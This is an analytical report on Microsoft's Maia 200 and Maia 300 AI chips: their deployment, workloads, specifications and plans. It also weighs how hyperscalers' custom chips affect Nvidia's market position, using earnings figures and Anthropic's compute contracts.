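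In August, ServeTheHome wrote that Microsoft was "preparing to deploy" Maia 200, but Nadella had already told investors on three calls that the chip was running. The calls are better evidence because executives can face legal action for misleading investors, while ServeTheHome was covering a technical talk live. ServeTheHome may also have meant the wider rollout that Microsoft described in October.

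Microsoft's wording did get stronger over the year, though. "Online" and "live" may mean only that the chips have power and a network connection. Nadella's July statement that the chip supported named families of models is a stronger claim, and Guthrie's October statement that it was serving production workloads is the clearest. Techzine wrote in May that Microsoft had already saved money by using the chip for its Copilot tools. If that is right, production use began by the spring.

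### How many chips there might be

Wall, who runs the Maia program, told Reuters that "we don't share production volumes", according to *Microsoft targets 300,000 AI chips for 2027 delivery*. The 300,000 chips in that headline are Maia 300s, so the figure doesn't indicate the number of Maia 200s.

Microsoft hasn't given a power figure for its Maia 200 fleet either, but it says it added about a gigawatt of data center capacity in each of the three quarters it reported in January, April and July. If each Maia 200 needs about 2.2 kW, including its share of the server, network and cooling, as in the earlier cost example, a full cluster of 6,144 chips would need about 13 megawatts, or 1.3% of one quarter's growth. To use a tenth of the three gigawatts, Microsoft would have had to install about 140,000 chips, or 23 full clusters.

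Nothing Microsoft has published suggests a number that large. On all three calls, Hood said the company's spending on short-lived equipment was mainly for GPUs and CPUs. That spending totaled roughly $74 billion over the three quarters. This is weak evidence that the Maia fleet is small, because Hood may have been using "GPUs" loosely to include Maia.

### Announced and confirmed workloads

In January, Microsoft published a long list of jobs for the chip. It has since confirmed some of them:

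| Workload | Plan in January | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | GPT-5.2, by name | In use by July, versions not named |
| Microsoft's MAI models | Yes | In use by July |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | Copilot in production by October, along with features in Teams |
| Microsoft Foundry | Yes | Expected by the end of 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | Not in Guthrie's post | Expected by the end of 2026 |
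| Synthetic data | Yes, among the first uses | Not confirmed |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Not confirmed |

**Foundry** is the clearest case of Maia 200's rollout taking longer than the January coverage implied. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200* reported that Microsoft was already using the chip for Foundry and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Microsoft's own news release said only that it "will soon" support them. Nine months later, Guthrie still expected Foundry and GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant, to start using it by the end of the year. As of early December, Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced that either has done so.

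Foundry is also harder to run on Maia than Copilot is. It offered more than 11,000 models in July, according to Microsoft's transcript, and Microsoft would have to prepare and test each one on Maia separately. When Foundry starts using the chip, it will probably be for only a few popular models.

**GPT-5.2** was at least running in tests on Maia 200 by January. Asked about Maia on that month's call, Nadella mentioned the performance Microsoft was getting from GPT-5.2 "in the gems at SP4", almost certainly a mistranscription of "GEMMs at FP4" (GEMM is the usual abbreviation for a matrix multiplication). In July, he said only that the chip supported OpenAI models. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by then, and Microsoft hasn't said whether Maia 200 runs it.

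The best evidence that Copilot makes serious use of the chip is an October post in which Nadella said Maia 200 delivers up to 1.7 times more tokens per watt across features in Teams and Copilot. The figure shows that Microsoft has compared the chip with something else in those products. It is a weak measure of efficiency, though, because "up to" describes the best case and Times of Oman gives no baseline.

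Nadella confirmed in July that some **MAI models** run on Maia 200 but didn't specify which. He also cited large savings in "GPU costs" from new MAI models, such as 89% for a voice model in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software. Based on his wording, those savings could come from smaller models that need fewer GPUs, or partly from moving work from GPUs to Maia.

Microsoft planned to use Maia 200 early on for **synthetic data and reinforcement learning**. Nadella said in January that Microsoft would start with inference and synthetic data for its Superintelligence team. Maia 200 now runs MAI models, so the team may well be using it for this work, but Nadella's prepared remarks in April and July didn't mention either use.

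### Maia's share of the traffic

Microsoft hasn't said what fraction of its inference runs on Maia 200. The most direct evidence available is Sina Finance's October report that Nvidia's GPUs still ran most of the workload. InfoQ reports that Maia is to become the primary inference system for Microsoft's own products from 2027, which implies that it wasn't the primary system in 2026.

Maia 200 could be "in production" with few chips deployed, because a small number of chips can handle a lot of requests. In the earlier roofline example, one chip took 0.37 seconds to read an 8,000-token prompt and write a 500-token answer with a 120-billion-weight model. At that rate, a single rack of 48 chips could answer about 11 million such requests a day. For comparison, Microsoft 365 Copilot had just over 30 million paid seats in July.

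A real rack would handle fewer, since the example assumes peak speeds and OpenAI's largest models may be much bigger. Still, Microsoft's public statements that Copilot runs on Maia 200 would be true whether the chip handled 2% or 60% of Copilot's requests.

### How the chip fits into Azure

Microsoft manages its cloud through the Azure control plane, the software that starts and stops machines, monitors them and assigns them work. According to Guthrie, Maia 200 connects to it directly, so Azure can handle security, diagnostics and performance data for each chip and rack. This is useful when hardware fails. If four chips on a tray share one copy of a model and one chip breaks, the copy stops working. The control plane needs to detect the failure quickly, send new requests elsewhere and take the tray out of service.

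The shared rack and power standards that Dighe and Levin describe let a data center take either Maia or GPU racks, but the heat from a Maia rack could have been an obstacle. Its 48 accelerators can give off 36 kW, before counting the processors, switches and power supplies. A rack of ordinary servers usually produces much less. Microsoft cools the Maia racks with a second-generation, closed-loop liquid system that Guthrie calls a Heat Exchanger Unit. The liquid picks up heat from the chips, releases it in the exchanger and flows back, so the system doesn't need a constant supply of fresh water.

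Some heat exchangers of this type release heat into the room's air, while others transfer it to the building's water pipes. If Microsoft's unit can release heat into the air, that would explain how a liquid-cooled rack can go into a building designed for air cooling.

Microsoft tested the cooling unit and the network before it had working chips. Guthrie says that because of this preparation, Maia 200 went from first silicon to the first data center rack in less than half the time of "comparable AI infrastructure programs". He doesn't say which programs those were or how many months Maia 200 took.

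### Sharing work between Maia and GPUs

The same tools can schedule work on Maia and on GPUs, but each model needs a separate version for each kind of chip, with its own kernels and often its own number format. A conversation's KV cache may also be laid out differently on each. Moving a half-written answer from a Maia chip to a GPU would mean converting the cache or reprocessing the whole text, so it makes more sense to choose the hardware before an answer starts.

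The two versions can also give slightly different answers, because FP4 and FP8 round numbers differently. Microsoft has to check that users won't notice a drop in quality when their requests go to the other chip. It hasn't published its rules for dividing requests between the two kinds of chip.

Microsoft has been more open about who gets scarce hardware first. On the January call, according to Microsoft's transcript, Hood said that new GPUs go first to its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and development, and that Azure customers get the rest. She said that if Azure had received all the GPUs from the previous two quarters, its growth would have been above 40%, compared with the reported 39%.

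Maia 200 was designed for work at the front of that queue. Moving Copilot requests to Maia can also help Azure customers who don't use the chip, because each request moved leaves a little more GPU capacity for them. That capacity was still short in April, according to Microsoft's transcript.

This also gives Microsoft a reason to keep the chip for itself. Its own services can run on either Maia or GPUs, but many outside customers depend on CUDA, so Microsoft can run Copilot on Maia and rent out the GPUs.

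### The Anthropic talks

On 21 May 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was in talks with Microsoft to use Maia 200 servers. CNBC then reported, citing an unnamed source, that the companies hadn't finalized a deal. Techzine described the talks as early.

Anthropic needed the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken publicly that month of "difficulties with compute" as use of Claude grew. Anthropic had promised in November 2025 to spend $30 billion on Azure, and Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Maia servers could have supplied part of that computing, although Microsoft was also providing Anthropic with more Nvidia capacity and building new clusters for it.

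A deal with Anthropic would have given Microsoft its first major outside user for the chip. *Anthropic and Microsoft explore AI chip partnership amid compute crunch* argues that it would also have validated years of investment in Microsoft's own processors. Techzine reports that Anthropic expected to help design the next Maia generation, so the deal could also have improved later processors.

Anthropic was unusually well prepared to try the chip because it already ran Claude on accelerators from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. It would still have had to write Maia kernels and check Claude's answers when the model ran in the chip's number formats. The move would have been much harder for a startup whose software supported only one kind of GPU.

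The companies don't appear to have announced a deal since. According to press reports in June, Claude on Azure was running on Nvidia's GB300 systems. In July, Nadella named OpenAI and MAI models as the ones Maia 200 supported, and he would have had good reason to mention Claude if it had been running there too. The talks may have ended or turned to Maia 300, but there is no public evidence for either.

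Microsoft's Copilot tools offer both Claude and OpenAI's models, and some of their work runs on Maia 200. This doesn't mean that Claude runs on the chip, because Microsoft can send requests for one model to Maia and requests for another to GPUs within the same product.

### Whether customers can rent one

As of early December 2026, outside customers can use Microsoft services that run on Maia 200, but Microsoft does not publicly offer the chip itself for rent. Private rental arrangements may exist, but none are publicly known.

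Quartz reported in May that Microsoft had not yet offered Maia 200 to Azure customers, though early coverage often suggested otherwise. The Tech Outlook wrote in January that the chip gave customers more options for running AI workloads on Azure. DeMichillie considered it most useful for customers with their own custom models. Its design might well suit them if they had access to it.

Microsoft's later announcements do not indicate a change. Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) says the planned Maia 300 systems would support the company's internal AI services. Kishan's November article mentions no way to rent Maia, and Guthrie's invitation to the SDK preview offered a simulator but no hardware to rent.

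Most people who use Maia 200 therefore do so through Copilot, with no obvious way to tell which chip generated a particular answer. If Foundry moves to Maia as planned, businesses that build on Foundry could use the chip through a model they select there. That might not help a company that has trained its own model, unless Microsoft also lets customers run their own models on Maia. For now, such a company can rent GPUs from Azure, or go to Amazon or Google if it wants a cloud provider's in-house chip.

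## From Maia 100 to Maia 300

Microsoft has announced three generations of Maia since 2023. Maia 100 apparently saw little use. Maia 200 reached production after a reported delay. Microsoft plans to deploy Maia 300 from 2027, in far larger numbers than it is known to have deployed before.

| | Maia 100 | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
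| Deployment | Due in early 2024 | From January 2026 | Due from 2027 |
| Intended work | Training and inference | Inference | Inference |
| TSMC process | 5 nm | 3 nm | 2 nm for computing, 3 nm for other functions |
| Computing dies | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Peak rate in the narrowest format | 3 PFLOPS (6-bit) | 10.1 PFLOPS (4-bit) | About 13.8 PFLOPS (4-bit, estimated below) |
| Main memory | 64 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
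| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| Power per chip | 500 W in use | 750 W | 1,000 W |

### Maia 100, a "pre-GPT" design

Microsoft's *Azure Maia for the era of AI* describes Maia 100 as the company's first in-house AI accelerator. Microsoft announced it at its annual Ignite conference. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft infrastructure AI and CPU* gives its other names as Athena and M100. The chip has 105 billion transistors on a die of about 820 mm², roughly the same area as Maia 200's. Xu and Ramakrishnan list twelve 400-gigabit-per-second Ethernet links, so Microsoft was already connecting its accelerators with Ethernet.

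Maia 100 was also the first chip to use the Microscaling (MX) number formats, according to Borkar, who runs Azure's hardware group. In the 6-bit version, 16 numbers share an 8-bit exponent, and each pair of numbers shares one more bit. Each number also has a sign bit and four bits of its own, so the average is 1 + 4 + 8/16 + 1/2 = 6 bits. Microsoft then worked with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm on the open MX standard that Maia 200 follows. NAND Research writes that Microsoft "abandoned" its proprietary formats. Microsoft did drop the exact layouts, but it kept the idea of a shared scale.

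When Microsoft announced Maia 100, Borkar told CNBC that the company was testing it with Bing's chatbot, GitHub Copilot and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. But in June 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft was using the chip only for internal testing, not to run any of its AI services. Almost three years after the tests with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft still only expected to move Copilot to Maia 200 by the end of 2026.

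Microsoft's staff call Maia 100 a pre-GPT design, presumably meaning that the main design decisions came before ChatGPT made serving large language models the most important job for such a chip. The label can't be literally true, because OpenAI released the first GPT model in 2018 and Microsoft began work on Athena in 2019, according to The Information. Microsoft announced the chip a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it would have been too far along for a major redesign when ChatGPT came out.

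The specifications fit this explanation. At six bits per weight, the 120-billion-weight model from the roofline example takes 90 GB, which is more than Maia 100's memory can hold. A small model would fit but run slowly. With one user and 16,384 tokens of context, Maia 100 would need at least 8.4 milliseconds per token to read the weights and cache of Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 2.2 milliseconds on Maia 200.

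### What changed in Maia 200

With Maia 200, Microsoft gave up on a chip for both training and inference. The changes in the chip's specifications mostly help with generating text:

- Memory bandwidth rose 3.9-fold and capacity 3.4-fold. These matter most for decode and for fitting large models on few chips.
- Peak arithmetic in the narrowest format also rose 3.4-fold, partly because that format went from six bits to four.
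- BF16 arithmetic, which training relies on, rose only 1.6-fold, from 0.8 to 1.27 PFLOPS.
- Bandwidth to other chips rose 2.3-fold, from 0.6 to 1.4 TB/s in each direction. NAND Research describes the new transport protocol as an evolution of Maia 100's.

Maia 100 could perform 444 BF16 operations in the time it took to load one byte from memory, while Maia 200 can perform 181. The newer chip is faster at both, but Microsoft increased compute by a smaller factor than memory bandwidth, which usually limits decode.

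Maia 200 appears to have less SRAM than Maia 100, even though more SRAM would help it avoid moving data. Xu and Ramakrishnan list about 500 MB for Maia 100, compared with 272 MB for Maia 200. The two figures may count different memories. If they are comparable, a likely reason for the drop is that SRAM gains so little from newer manufacturing processes.

NAND Research puts the increase in power at 50% over Maia 100's advertised specifications. That is the increase from 500 W, the power at which Microsoft ran the older chip. Xu and Ramakrishnan write that Microsoft designed Maia 100 for up to 700 W, and the increase from that limit is only 7%.

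### The delay to "Braga"

The same month it reported on Maia 100's limited use, The Information wrote that Microsoft's next AI chip, code-named Braga, was at least six months late. Microsoft had hoped to install it in data centers in 2025, but mass production had slipped to 2026. The Information attributed the delay to unexpected design changes, a staff shortage and high turnover.

Press coverage of Maia 200's launch in January 2026 identified the chip as Braga, and the dates fit. Microsoft had some of the chips running in Iowa that month, so it met the revised schedule but probably missed the original one.

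This seems to conflict with Guthrie's claim that Maia 200 went from first silicon to its first data center rack in less than half the time of comparable programs. Both can be true, because "first silicon" means the first working chips to come back from the factory, and any design delay happens before then. For example, if design takes 30 months instead of a planned 24, cutting the time from first silicon to a rack from 12 months to 6 only brings the project back to its planned total of 36 months.

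Guthrie's claim is therefore evidence that Microsoft prepared its racks, network and software well, not that it develops chips quickly. Without the dates of first silicon and the first rack, outsiders can't check even the narrower claim.

The Information also reported that Braga would fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This was about half right, since Maia 200 has two-thirds of the B300's peak FP4 rate and half its BF16 rate, but matches it in FP8 and uses little more than half the power.

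In July 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft had responded to the delays by planning less ambitious designs through 2028. These included a possible 2027 chip, Maia 280, that would link at least two Braga chips. The chip Microsoft has since announced for 2027 is more ambitious, with a new manufacturing process and a new generation of memory. Either Microsoft changed its plans again or the report described only one of several options.

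### How Maia 300 differs

Microsoft introduced Maia 300 on 12 October 2026. In August, *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (Abdullahi, 2026) had reported that the unveiling could come as soon as September.

Maia 200 does all its computing on one die, which has almost no room to grow. Maia 300 spreads the work over four smaller dies, or chiplets, in one package. According to Deutscher, eight stacks of HBM4 surround them, and other chiplets manage power and move data in and out. Reuters reports that TSMC makes these supporting chiplets on a cheaper 3-nanometer process. Smaller dies also reduce waste, because a defect ruins less silicon.

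This differs less from Nvidia's approach than Reuters suggests. Reuters says Nvidia uses "one massive computing chip", but Nvidia's B300 already has two large dies.

Chiplets make programming harder, though. Peddie explains that Maia 300's memory is non-uniform, which means a computing chiplet can reach nearby memory faster than memory on the far side of the package. Software has to place data close to the chiplet that uses it. Microsoft's programmers already decide where data goes in Maia 200's SRAM, so this extends their current approach, but they will probably have to retune many of their fastest kernels.

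Some of the other changes address weaknesses in Maia 200:

- **Softmax.** This step may have limited Maia 200's attention speed. Peddie reports that Maia 300's vector engines have new instructions for it.
- **Storage formats.** Maia 300 can store numbers in less than three bits and convert them in hardware. This would cut the memory traffic for weights by more than a quarter compared with FP4, for any model that stays accurate at that precision.
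- **Network inside the tray.** Direct links now join pairs of accelerators instead of groups of four, and switches carry the rest of the traffic, so less bandwidth is tied to particular pairs of chips.
- **Rack size.** Each rack holds 96 accelerators instead of 48. The 64-chip DeepSeek example from earlier, which had to span two Maia 200 racks, would fit in one.

The largest group, which Microsoft calls a superpod, has 128 racks and 12,288 accelerators, according to Peddie. That is twice the size of the largest Maia 200 system. InfoQ notes that one Ethernet network still carries all the traffic, including KV caches sent from prefill chips to decode chips. Operators can choose how many chips to assign to each stage, which would mean more for prefill in a service that reads long documents and more for decode in a chat service.

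A rack draws 167 kW at full load. Liquid removes more than 80% of the heat, and air removes the rest. As with Maia 200, Microsoft can add a heat-exchanger unit to run the racks in older, air-cooled data centers.

Schilling (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300*, puts the chip's own power at 1 kW. At that power, Maia 300's 18 TB/s of memory bandwidth is 1.9 times as much per watt as Maia 200's 7 TB/s at 750 W, which fits Peddie's statement that Maia 300 gets roughly twice as much.

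### "Seven times" is per rack

Microsoft says a Maia 300 rack can produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. Deutscher compares it with "a system" that uses Maia 200, which could mean one with the same number of chips, but Peddie more clearly compares full racks. The new rack has twice as many accelerators, so each one produces up to 3.5 times as many tokens as a Maia 200.

The gain comes mainly from memory. Peddie reports that computing performance rises by up to 36%. This must be per chip, because a 36% rise per rack would make each new chip slower than the old one. If the figure applies to FP4, Maia 300's peak is about 13.8 PFLOPS. Memory bandwidth per chip rises by 157%, which could explain a gain of about 2.6 times in work limited by memory bandwidth, but not one of 3.5 times.

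A limit on delay could explain the rest. Take the roofline example again, with 120 billion weights in FP4 and 8,000 tokens of context per user. This table gives each chip's highest possible decode output, assuming peak memory bandwidth:

| Longest acceptable time per token | Maia 200, tokens per second | Maia 300, tokens per second | Gain per chip | Gain per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3,900 | 11,100 | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |
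| 20 ms | 3,100 | 11,100 | 3.6 times | 7.1 times |
| 12 ms | 1,500 | 10,100 | 6.7 times | 13 times |

With a strict limit on delay, Maia 200 can read only a few users' caches after reading the weights. Maia 300 reads the same weights in well under half the time, so it can serve many more users within the limit. Microsoft's figure is therefore plausible for an ordinary service target, even without better software or narrower formats. But neither Peddie nor Deutscher gives the model or the delay Microsoft assumed, and a different choice could easily have produced five or ten instead of seven. The figure is also a forecast for racks that Microsoft has not yet put into production.

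The larger rack also uses more power. According to Peddie, Microsoft says performance per watt improved by more than 2.5 times. If a 167 kW rack does seven times the work with 2.5 times the efficiency, a Maia 200 rack draws about 60 kW, or 1.2 kW for each accelerator and its share of the other equipment.

Microsoft's efficiency claims for Maia 200 and Maia 300 are hard to reconcile. In October, Nadella said Maia 200 delivered up to 1.7 times the output per watt on Teams and Copilot features, and The Straits Times reports that this is relative to leading GPU systems. If Maia 300 is at least 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, it should beat the same systems by a factor of more than four on the same work, but Microsoft claims an advantage of only 40%. The two comparisons must use different GPUs or different tasks, and the phrase "up to" suggests that the Maia 200 figure comes from an especially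 favorable comparison.

Maia 300 will also face stronger competition when it arrives than Maia 200 did. Deutscher notes that Maia 300 has the same memory capacity as Nvidia's Rubin but about 20% less memory bandwidth, and Rubin is already running in 2026.

### The plan for 2027

In February 2026, Microsoft presented Maia 200 as one option among several. Shrout wrote that it was not "a blanket replacement" for the other accelerators in Azure, and that Microsoft would use it where its software and workloads suited the chip. Under the October plan, Microsoft now intends to make Maia the primary inference system for its own products, with deployments of several gigawatts.

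The timing is less definite than some headlines suggest. Large deployments are due to start in 2027, but Deutscher reports that Maia will become the primary source of inference capacity "over time". Peddie adds that Microsoft hasn't said what share of its AI work Maia will handle, whether measured in requests, computing power or money. Without a share and a date, it will be hard to say that Microsoft has missed the target.

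Reports of how many chips Microsoft wants also differ by a factor of three. Abdullahi wrote in August that it was seeking TSMC capacity for more than 300,000 in 2027. In October, Reuters reported that it planned to deploy potentially more than a million that year. Each accelerator accounts for about 1.74 kW of a rack's power, so the two figures imply very different programs:

| | 300,000 chips | 1 million chips |
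|---|---|---|
| Racks | 3,125 | About 10,400 |
| Power, before cooling the building | 0.5 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Share of a year's new capacity, at 1 GW a quarter | 13% | 43% |
| HBM4 stacks needed | 2.4 million | 8 million |

Only the larger figure comes close to "multi-gigawatt". Microsoft may have increased its order after August, or the smaller figure may cover only part of it. Someone may also have counted each accelerator's four computing chiplets separately, since 300,000 accelerators contain 1.2 million chiplets, but this is only a guess and nothing in Reuters' wording suggests it. The multi-gigawatt total may also include Maia 200s and chips that Microsoft installs after 2027. Sina Finance describes it as a total for Maia chips in general, with Maia 300 included from 2027.

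Microsoft can probably afford the plan. At the earlier example's illustrative price of $25,000 per accelerator, including server and network equipment, a million would cost $25 billion. Maia 300 will probably cost more because of its newer process and memory, but Reuters reports that Microsoft expected to spend more than $175 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. Getting enough HBM4 and 2-nanometer production could be harder.

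Microsoft's record gives some reason to doubt the schedule. Maia 100 didn't become a major part of its services, and Maia 200 was reportedly at least six months late. Maia 300 also introduces chiplets, a new process and a new type of memory at once, and a problem with any of them could delay it. But Microsoft has now run a Maia chip in production, which it apparently hadn't done on any scale when it was finishing Maia 200, and much of the network design, cooling and software approach carries over. A start in 2027 is therefore quite believable, but a million chips within that year would require a much faster rollout than Microsoft achieved with either earlier generation.

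## Custom chips and Nvidia's position in the market

Microsoft plans to install large numbers of Maia 300s, and Amazon and Google already do much of their AI work on their own chips. When Microsoft announced Maia 200 in January 2026, some of the press presented it as another challenge to Nvidia, arguing that hyperscalers were eroding Nvidia's dominance. But Nvidia's data-center revenue for August to October 2026 was more than twice that of a year earlier. Nvidia could still be losing share, because the whole market is growing very fast. Whether it is depends partly on how one measures share.

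### Four measures of market share

- **Revenue** is what buyers pay for chips. A company that makes chips for its own use doesn't sell them, so they don't count.
- **Units** are the number of chips, however fast or slow each one is.
- **Installed computing power** is the combined arithmetic rate of all the chips that companies own. The research group behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses it in "H100-equivalents", by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit rate by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. By the same rule, a Maia 200 would count as about 2.6.
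- **Share of inference** is the proportion of tokens or requests that each kind of chip handles. It is the most relevant measure for a chip like Maia, but nobody appears to publish it for the whole market.

Suppose Nvidia sells 100,000 B300s in a year, and Amazon installs 100,000 Trainium3s in its own data centers. Using the specifications and the decode example from earlier sections, Nvidia's share of these 200,000 chips could be anything from half to all:

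| Measure | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Units | 50% |
| Memory bandwidth | 62% |
| Peak FP8 arithmetic | 67% |
| Tokens per second in the decode example | 69% |
| Peak FP4 arithmetic | 86% |
| Revenue from chip sales | 100% |

Epoch AI writes that the choice of number format usually doesn't matter, because most chips speed up in proportion as the numbers get narrower. Trainium3 is an exception, since it runs FP4 no faster than FP8.

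Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the computing power is less than a year old, so a change in what companies buy should change its makeup fairly quickly. A single figure can't show whether Nvidia's share is rising or falling, though. The estimates are also rough, with most of the 90% confidence intervals spanning about a factor of two, and Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon's Trainium chips.

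### What Nvidia has reported

Nvidia's results for the five quarters to October 2026 show rapid growth throughout:

| Quarter | Total revenue | Data-center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51.2 billion |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | $68.1 billion | About $61–63 billion (estimate) |
| February to April 2026 | $81.6 billion | About $73–76 billion (estimate) |
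| May to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion |
| August to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion |

Nvidia reported the total revenue figures. The two estimates assume that data centers' share of revenue stayed between the 90% that Nvidia reported for late 2025 and the 92.5% in its *Quarterly Results* (2026) for May to July.

Nvidia reported that its data-center revenue in the latest quarter was 110% higher than a year earlier. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's filing, gives $60.1 billion for hyperscalers and $47.5 billion for all other data-center customers. Revenue from the other customers grew by 195%, so they must have spent about $16 billion in the same quarter of 2025, which leaves about $35 billion for the hyperscalers. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers therefore grew by only about 71%, and the hyperscalers'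 share of its data-center revenue fell from 69% to 56%.

One would expect this if companies that design their own chips were moving some of their spending away from Nvidia. For comparison, Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than doubled its capital spending over the same period, from $24 billion to $51.4 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

The figures suggest that Nvidia's share of hyperscalers' spending has fallen, but they don't prove it. Capital spending includes land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and Alphabet is only one hyperscaler. Large cloud companies also rent GPUs from smaller ones, and Nvidia may count those GPUs as sales to the smaller companies.

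### What Amazon and Google disclose

Amazon reports a "run rate" for its chip business, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It has grown quickly:

- Early in 2026, The Stack reported over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor.
- For the first quarter, Amazon gave over $20 billion.
- For the second quarter, Amazon gave over $25 billion. This includes Nitro, its chips for networking, storage and security.

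None of these figures is for Trainium alone. Amazon also rents out most of its chips instead of selling them, so a chip's revenue arrives over several years. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, estimated in April that the run rate would be about $50 billion if the business sold its chips to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and to others. Amazon's actual chip revenue was about 7% of Nvidia's data-center revenue at the time, and Jassy's hypothetical figure was about 17%.

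Demand for Trainium appears strong. Converge Digest reports that it has more than $225 billion in revenue commitments tied to it, and that Trainium2 is largely sold out and Trainium3 nearly so. According to Wallstreetcn's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), Amazon also plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027.

Google has started selling TPUs for use in other companies' data centers. In April, MarketBeat (2026) reported that Google would sell the hardware to select customers, with most of the revenue due in 2027. Haranas (2026) reported that by October, Google Cloud had more than 100 significant TPU customers and that sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to its growth. Google Cloud didn't give a dollar figure for those sales.

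ComSoc Techblog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak forecasts sales of 0.3 gigawatts of Google's TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts, worth $84 billion, in 2027. At the same price per gigawatt, sales in the second half of 2026 would be about $8 billion, compared with the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-center business took in during a single quarter.

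If the 2027 forecast is right, Google would become a much more serious competitor. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If Nvidia also meets its $130 billion forecast for the current quarter, its revenue would reach about $740 billion that year, and Google's TPU sales would equal 11% of that.

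Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in September that its TPU sales business was twice the size of its nearest hyperscaler rival's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). If he was comparing it with Amazon's $25 billion, TPU sales would be running at $50 billion a year, or half of Google Cloud's revenue at the time. That is implausible, so he was probably comparing something narrower, such as accelerators alone, or counting signed orders.

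### Anthropic's contracts

Contracts with outside customers are a better test of custom chips than internal use, because a cloud company can simply decide to run its own services on its own hardware. The most important case is Anthropic, which runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs and has made very large commitments for all three:

| Date | Supplier | Chips | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
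| October 2025 | Google | TPUs | Up to a million chips, over 1 GW |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs, as far as is known | $30 billion |
| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | TPUs | About 3.5 GW from 2027 |
| 2026 | Amazon | Trainium | Over $100 billion in ten years |
| 2026 | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $45 billion |

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from capefearadvisors, gives the size of the October agreement. The 3.5-gigawatt figure comes from a Broadcom filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Broadcom helps Google develop and supply TPUs. The Amazon and SpaceX figures come from the investment site inter.capital, which also reports that either side can leave the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice.

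At Nowak's implied price of about $26 billion per gigawatt, the April agreement alone would cover about $90 billion of TPU systems. That is slightly less than Nvidia's data-center business now earns in a quarter, but it is a very large order for a chip that Google until recently offered only through its own cloud. Lenders have also backed such deals, and Epoch AI has identified roughly $35 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems that Anthropic is leasing.

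Anthropic is not an entirely independent judge of the chips, because some of its suppliers are also its investors. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a $5 billion investment by Amazon on 20 April 2026, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain milestones. Good terms from Amazon could make its Trainium chips more attractive than they would be on the open market. Still, Anthropic's business depends on these chips running Claude well, and Amazon's investment is far smaller than the computing bill.

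There is less public detail about other buyers. Amazon said in July that OpenAI had made a multi-year commitment to its chips. In October, Amazon (2026) listed new AWS agreements with OpenAI and Meta but didn't give their sizes or say they were for Trainium. Google has a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a company that will offer TPU systems to customers. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google also owns a minority stake in Crux AI. The contract is therefore weaker evidence of outside demand than its size suggests.

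### The case that Nvidia's position is eroding

Custom chips are taking inference work that would otherwise go to GPUs. Inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Amazon says that Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses use AI models, runs most of its inference on Trainium. This shows that a hyperscaler can run a very large commercial service mainly on its own chips. Trainium doesn't necessarily handle most inference on AWS, however, since many customers rent GPUs there and run their own models.

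At the end of 2025, Google owned more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, a lead Epoch AI attributes to Google's TPUs. As Google and Amazon start selling chips for use outside their own clouds, they will compete with Nvidia for customers it could previously count on.

Custom chips also give buyers bargaining power with Nvidia, even if they would rather not switch. Nvidia has a lot of room to offer discounts, because its gross margin is about 75%. Nowak expects Google to sell TPU systems at a gross margin of 30%. The gap between these margins somewhat overstates the difference in price, because Google's costs include Broadcom's profit.

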